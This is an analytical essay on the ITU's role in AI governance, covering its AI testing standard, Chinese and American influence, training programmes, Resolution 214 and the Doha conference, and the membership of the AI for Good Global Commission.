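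There is demand for a system like this. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) reports that officials at the summit repeatedly said they had no dependable way to evaluate the AI systems they were being offered. An education ministry with no testing laboratory could buy only chatbots with a pass under F.748.44. The Recommendation describes what kinds of questions to ask, but somebody still has to choose the questions and decide which answers are right. For example, an examiner in Beijing and one in Taipei would probably mark the same answer about Taiwan's status differently.

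### China's part in the work

Stokel-Walker concludes that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy. Chinese institutions are well placed to write them at the ITU. CAICT has a role in testing, and Chinese experts lead the ITU's new focus group on embodied AI, which covers AI systems with a physical body, such as robots. CAICT wrote in its report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026), that global competition over AI standards was intensifying.

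Of the 221 written contributions to Study Group 17's June meeting, about 78 came from South Korea and 73 from China. The United Kingdom sent about 18 and the United States one. These contributions covered all of the group's security work, not only AI. Sending many papers does not guarantee influence over the final text, but those who send drafts help decide where the discussion starts.

The ITU's defenders reply that anyone could have taken part. Seizo Onoe, who directs the standardisation bureau, says that every participant is heard and each step is taken by consensus (ITU, 2025). People from any member country can join the agent focus group for free. The OpenID Foundation, whose login standards many Western companies use, spoke at one of the preparatory workshops (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*, 2026). Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group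 17, works for the American company Broadcom. He complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have planned it, they have organized themselves".

This is a good answer for American companies. They have the money and the engineers, and they are plainly interested in the subject, since *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's paper on agent identity drew over 600 formal responses. But the companies prefer to work elsewhere, and governments do the same for testing. The United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and others compare methods in a separate network, and China is not among the members listed in Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

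The answer is much weaker for poorer countries. African states supplied about 8 of the 221 contributions in June, and Brazil's two were the only ones from Latin America. Joining may be free, but the study group held more than 120 sessions in seven working days, and few African ministries can spare enough specialists to follow them. Consensus protects a country only if it has someone present to object. Yet poorer countries are probably the most likely to adopt an ITU test unchanged, because they lack institutes to write their own.

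The worry about China is more serious for testing than for identity. A French company's expert co-chairs the identity group, South Korea sent even more papers to the group's parent body than China did, and anyone can check a digital signature without sharing the views of the people who designed the format. Test questions involve far more judgement. CAICT's partners could reduce the problem by publishing the questions and letting institutes in other countries add their own, though developers could then train their models on them.

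### The 2025 review

In 2025 Bogdan-Martin ordered a review that catalogued more than 100 ITU activities on AI, rated each for priority, risk, funding and potential to grow, and considered whether to expand, keep or end it. The review led to a single programme with three pillars: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. The first pillar includes AI for Good and practical tools, such as a map that uses AI to find people whom mobile disaster warnings cannot reach. The map has results for 33 countries.

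The ITU has three bureaus under separately elected directors, so it needed such an inventory, at least to avoid duplicating work. But the ITU's report to the Council lists no activity that the review ended, and it concludes with a request for more money.

The same report counts over 470 ITU AI standards and related publications, published or in development. Four months earlier, ITU's *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025) had called the same number simply "AI standards". The total therefore includes unfinished drafts and documents that are not standards. Many of the finished standards are narrow. For instance, the AI Standards Hub lists Recommendations on data annotation and on detecting how drivers behave, and other ITU work uses AI to run telephone networks. Engineers may find these very useful, but the total is a poor measure of how far the ITU has built values into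 AI.

### Training: courses and results

The AI Skills Coalition is the ITU's main response to the shortage of AI skills in developing countries. Bogdan-Martin told the summit that the coalition had 70 partners and offered more than 200 courses in 13 languages. With Google and the musician will.i.am, the ITU is also preparing to train teachers and set up AI clubs for pupils aged 10 to 18 in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire.

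These figures describe what is on offer, but not how many people finish a course or what they can do afterwards. The Coalition aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025, but the March 2026 report to the Council does not state whether it succeeded. The report does give figures for smaller projects. Workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia trained 253 people from 16 member states, and a community of young AI leaders has more than 650 members in over 100 hubs, or about six per hub.

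A course on AI governance comes closest to producing a result outsiders could check. Participants draft a five-year plan for governing AI, and the ITU could ask them a year later whether their governments had adopted any of it. The course began in Geneva in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries, and later ran in Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Americas. For the online courses, the ITU could publish completion rates and test people before and after. Without figures like these, nobody can tell whether the Coalition is narrowing the skills gap Bogdan-Martin describes.

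## Whether the ITU should help govern AI, and who should have a say

If Anthony Rutkowski, a former counsellor to two ITU Secretaries-General, describes the American proposal at the Doha conference correctly, the United States tried to stop work like the ITU's course on AI governance. The Trump administration does not want the UN to govern AI. Some civil society groups complain instead that governments and companies have too much say in the ITU's AI work and everyone else has too little. Bogdan-Martin cannot change her agency's mandate, but she has much more control over whom she invites.

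### What Resolution 214 allows

The member states adopted their first resolution on AI, which set rules for the ITU's work on it, in Bucharest in 2022, at the conference that first elected her. The United States, which now objects to that work, helped write the resolution. It and Canada proposed one text, European governments proposed another, and the conference combined them, as Rutkowski recounts in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*.

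In *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, the ITU's member states told the agency, "within its mandate and core competencies", to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and other information and communication technologies (ICTs), and to encourage the networks and services that people need to use AI. The continuing work includes studies and training on how AI can make ICTs more efficient.

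The Secretary-General must focus the ITU's AI efforts on those two aims. But the states also told her to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, and gave AI for Good as an example. They did not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics.

Software that predicts faults in a telephone network clearly fits these instructions. The farming advice service that the ITU supports in Lesotho with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also fits, because of the clause on sustainable development. F.748.44, the standard for testing AI models, is harder to justify, since testing a chatbot's reasoning does little for telecommunications. The resolution treats AI and ICTs as separate things that can support each other. The ITU could argue that an AI model is itself an ICT, which is a natural use of the term, but then the limit would exclude almost nothing.

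The ITU has interpreted its instructions broadly. In its 2024 report on the resolution, it said its standards work had "cultivated common understandings on AI policy, regulation, and technology", and it also mentioned AI ethics. Its academic advisers are preparing a report that covers artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. On 16 November 2026, while delegates were still negotiating in Doha, the ITU and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference launched a pledge on AI's climate footprint. According to ITU (2026), signatories commit to measurable action, including using low- and zero-emission power. Data centres are part of the ICT sector, so the pledge is easier to defend under the resolution than a report on general intelligence.

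Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, foresaw some of this in *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022). It predicted that the resolution would leave the ITU's mandate unchanged and lead to modest results, such as guidance documents. It also warned of later attempts to extend the ITU's work on AI, and expected the ITU's conferences on standards and development to pass their own AI resolutions.

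The ITU's standards assembly adopted a resolution on AI, Resolution 101, in New Delhi in 2024, and its development conference adopted another, Resolution 91, in Baku in November 2025. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU, 2025) lists the Baku resolution as "Artificial intelligence technologies in telecommunication development". Egypt proposed it, and it directs the ITU's development sector to provide technical help and training, mainly to poorer countries. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* calls it a "binding recommendation", but it gives work to the ITU and imposes no AI rules on member states.

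Egypt's part in the resolution makes it harder to blame the ITU's staff alone for the wider scope. According to MEA Tech Watch, Egyptian officials worked through the concerns of regional groups and individual countries until they reached a consensus. ITU's *WTDC 25 Provisional Final Report* (2025) records 160 member states at the Baku conference. Many of these governments want help with AI, and the Development Bureau is a natural body to provide it.

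### The Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

The ITU's most direct involvement in AI governance comes from the UN General Assembly, which has nearly the same member states. In 2025 the Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Scientific Panel. The ITU runs the secretariat of both jointly with UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

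The ITU and UNESCO coordinated preparations for the Dialogue and worked with its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The secretariat's three bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the Panel's 40 places. The ITU then helped start the Panel and set up its thematic groups. These roles do not let the ITU decide what the Panel finds or what governments do about it, but reviewing candidates gives it some influence because the choice of experts affects which risks the Panel takes seriously.

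In her March 2026 report to the ITU Council, Bogdan-Martin described the agency's AI programme as "grounded in mandates adopted by Member States" in ITU and UN resolutions. This is a good answer for the Dialogue and the Panel. The ITU reports that the Assembly asked Guterres to draw on the whole UN system for them, including a working group on AI that the ITU and UNESCO co-chair. The working group coordinates more than 60 UN bodies and has written a paper on AI governance. The New Delhi and Baku resolutions recognise its work.

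The General Assembly can make requests of the ITU, but the Plenipotentiary Conference decides what the ITU may do with its own staff and budget. At its meeting in Doha, the conference could have told the ITU to leave AI governance to the rest of the UN.

### The American case

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to AP (2026). The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Russia, China and US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

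Lauren Lovelace of the US mission argued that the Panel went far beyond the UN's remit, and that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" and would instead work with like-minded countries. She also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members. This was partly a criticism of the ITU, which had helped review the candidates.

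The Panel assesses evidence and cannot make rules, so "dictate" is the wrong word for what it does. But scientific findings can become the basis for standards, and governments can write standards into law. A government that opposes global rules on AI therefore has a reason to object early. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument about the internet before the Doha conference. It noted that the UN's role in internet policy had so far been advisory, and urged democracies to unite against any new attempt to give the ITU control.

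Lovelace's worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable in a body where every state has an equal vote, but refusing to take part is a poor way to reduce that influence. The Panel has two American and two Chinese members, so China has no obvious advantage there. But in the ITU's standards work, Chinese institutions have gained influence partly because American companies prefer to work elsewhere.

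American doubts about UN institutions for AI predate President Trump. Devex reported that the Biden administration discouraged the UN's ambitions to govern AI while Guterres's advisers were proposing an AI office in the UN secretariat and a global fund starting with $10 billion. Yet in March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with the support of 123 countries, including China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution*. Biden's officials were willing to agree on principles at the UN but wary of giving it new institutions. The Trump administration went further by voting against a panel of scientists.

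### The fight over the text in Doha

The United States submitted its proposal on Resolution 214 as Addendum 10 to its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), which the ITU posted on 25 October, two weeks before the conference opened. Rutkowski published his criticism on 2 November. According to the summary of his article, the proposal would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

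These details come from an opponent of the proposal, and "prohibit" may be stronger than the American wording. If he is right, the ITU might have to end its course for officials who are writing AI governance plans. Its role as a secretariat for the Global Dialogue would also be awkward, because the General Assembly would want its help with AI governance while its own member states had forbidden that work. The new term, "superintelligence", would add to the confusion. It has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, which does not describe software that routes phone calls.

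The United States had proposed in March to leave the ITU's constitution and convention unchanged. It argued that states could change the agency's policies more effectively by other means. Revising a resolution is one of those means, and a revision is much easier to reverse than a treaty amendment, so a later American government could ask to restore the old text.

Five other proposals to revise the resolution came from the African Telecommunications Union, the European group CEPT, Australia, the Arab states, and China, India and Viet Nam together. Rutkowski calls them all modest. If so, none of these governments, including rivals of the United States, had yet tried to use Resolution 214 to make the ITU an AI regulator, the outcome the United States was trying to prevent.

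*Call for AI Red Lines* (Hill, 2025) asked an ITU expert group to consider binding treaty provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunications services. The group was reviewing the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty last revised in 2012. Fewer than half of the ITU's members signed that revision, mainly because others did not want the treaty to cover the internet. A treaty on AI would probably divide them at least as badly. Tomas Lamanauskas, Bogdan-Martin's deputy, said in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

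The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, took a position between Hill's and the American one. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) supports ITU studies of AI as long as they stay within the agency's technical remit and do not duplicate work elsewhere. This would allow the work on agent identity, which builds on an ITU security standard, but would make general advice on AI policy harder to justify.

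The conference ended on 27 November, but the public cannot yet read its resolutions. They are in the provisional Final Acts, which the ITU has posted for authorised users only, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Of the 179 member states that took part, 158 signed the Final Acts.

According to the ITU's short summary, as related in Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), the states agreed to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" and to support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient ICTs. They also agreed to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the outcome as an expansion of the ITU's AI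 work.

Efficiency was already in the 2022 resolution. Security and interoperability are new emphases, and they suit the work on identifying AI agents. The summary still uses the term "artificial intelligence", which suggests that the American proposal to change the name failed. It does not mention governance, regulation or ethics, so the states may have banned work on those subjects or left the question open, as they did in 2022. Until the ITU publishes the resolution, only authorised users can tell how much of the American proposal survived.

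### An American in an international post

The United States backed Bogdan-Martin throughout this dispute. In February 2026, two weeks after the vote against the Panel, *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (Convergencia Latina, 2026) reported that Arielle Roth, the head of the US telecommunications agency NTIA, supported Bogdan-Martin's re-election. Roth also said that the United States would fight any attempt to make the ITU an internet regulator. After the election, *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (Neenan, 2026) described her as the US's preferred candidate.

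These positions are compatible because American satellite and phone companies depend on the ITU's work on radio frequencies and orbits, so the US government has good reason to want a capable person in charge whatever it thinks of the AI programme. It may also have expected an American Secretary-General to be less keen than a rival candidate to extend the ITU's powers.

The ITU constitution forbids Bogdan-Martin to treat such expectations as orders. Elected officials and staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority. Member states must likewise respect the international character of the officials' work and not try to influence them in it. The United States may propose in Doha that the ITU stop working on AI governance, because other states can amend or reject the proposal. But it may not privately tell the Secretary-General to delay the Global Dialogue.

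This rule is much better at preventing orders than at preventing caution, because an official who wants another term can work out what her government would like without being told. Bogdan-Martin's refusal to comment on Trump's plan for AI regulation could be an example of such caution, though she also had diplomatic reasons for it. However, the ITU kept working for the Panel after the United States had voted against it, and she helped to open the Global Dialogue four months before her own re-election. This is some evidence of independence, but not strong evidence, because abandoning the work would have offended many of the states whose votes she needed.

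### The Global Commission and the open letter

The dispute over participation concerns the AI for Good Global Commission, which Bogdan-Martin presented in July 2026 with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state, leaders of UN bodies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The US and Chinese governments are not represented. The Commission is meant to widen access to AI, build trust in it and narrow digital divides, but it cannot make rules.

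Stokel-Walker reports that it has no members from civil society or universities. An open letter to Bogdan-Martin, whom his article mistakenly calls the UN Secretary-General, objected that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, an expert on child safety at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argues that organisations working with marginalised people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI.

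Bogdan-Martin's Kiswahili example supports Livingstone's point. If a chatbot gave pregnant women bad advice, midwives and local health charities would probably find out long before a head of state or the company that built the chatbot. A commission that wants to build trust in AI needs people who will report such problems to it, and executives whose companies sell AI chips and services have a commercial reason to play them down.

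The case for the Commission's membership is stronger on access. Nvidia makes the chips, Amazon and Microsoft own data centres, and presidents can change national policy. Academics and charities cannot supply any of these things. A smaller group of powerful people may also find it easier to agree on a project and pay for it, but the Commission already has more than 40 members, and a few more would not make it much slower.

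The new Commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to promote internet access. Stokel-Walker notes that after 15 years of its advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline, and takes this as a sign of the limits of voluntary initiatives. That judgment is a little harsh, because a much larger share was offline in 2010. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement the Broadband Commission caused, since phones became cheaper and operators would have extended their networks anyway. The new Commission will have the same difficulty showing results unless it sets targets that outsiders can check.

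Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights group, says the Global Dialogue warned about the humanitarian risks of AI, while the AI for Good summit "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means". Access Now planned its own event, "Not AI for Good", for the following week.

Coppi's description is too sweeping, because Bogdan-Martin's own keynote began with AI's harms. Civil society groups were also included elsewhere in Geneva that week. *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026) describes how the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, took part in a forum on digital development that the ITU coordinates. In January, the ITU had helped lead the drafting of a joint statement on children's rights and AI, which more than 60 partners signed. Since the ITU can work with such groups, their absence from the Commission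 is harder to explain.

Stokel-Walker's article includes no response from Bogdan-Martin or the ITU to the letter. Lamanauskas's remarks weaken the most obvious defence, which is that the Commission does not govern anything and the letter's complaint about AI governance is therefore misplaced. He said that without binding global rules, countries are left with national frameworks that apply globally and company policies that reach users wherever they live. For a country without its own AI laws, decisions by Microsoft or Amazon may matter more than anything the UN adopts, and the Commission gives those companies regular access to heads of state.

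Bogdan-Martin can do little about who takes part in the ITU's formal decisions. At the Plenipotentiary Conference, non-governmental members attend as observers, with no vote and few chances to speak. She had campaigned on cooperation with outsiders, but in 2022 the member states rejected proposals to open discussions of internet policy to more of them. But no treaty reserves the Commission's seats for governments and companies, so she could press for academics and civil society groups to join it without asking the member states to change any resolution.
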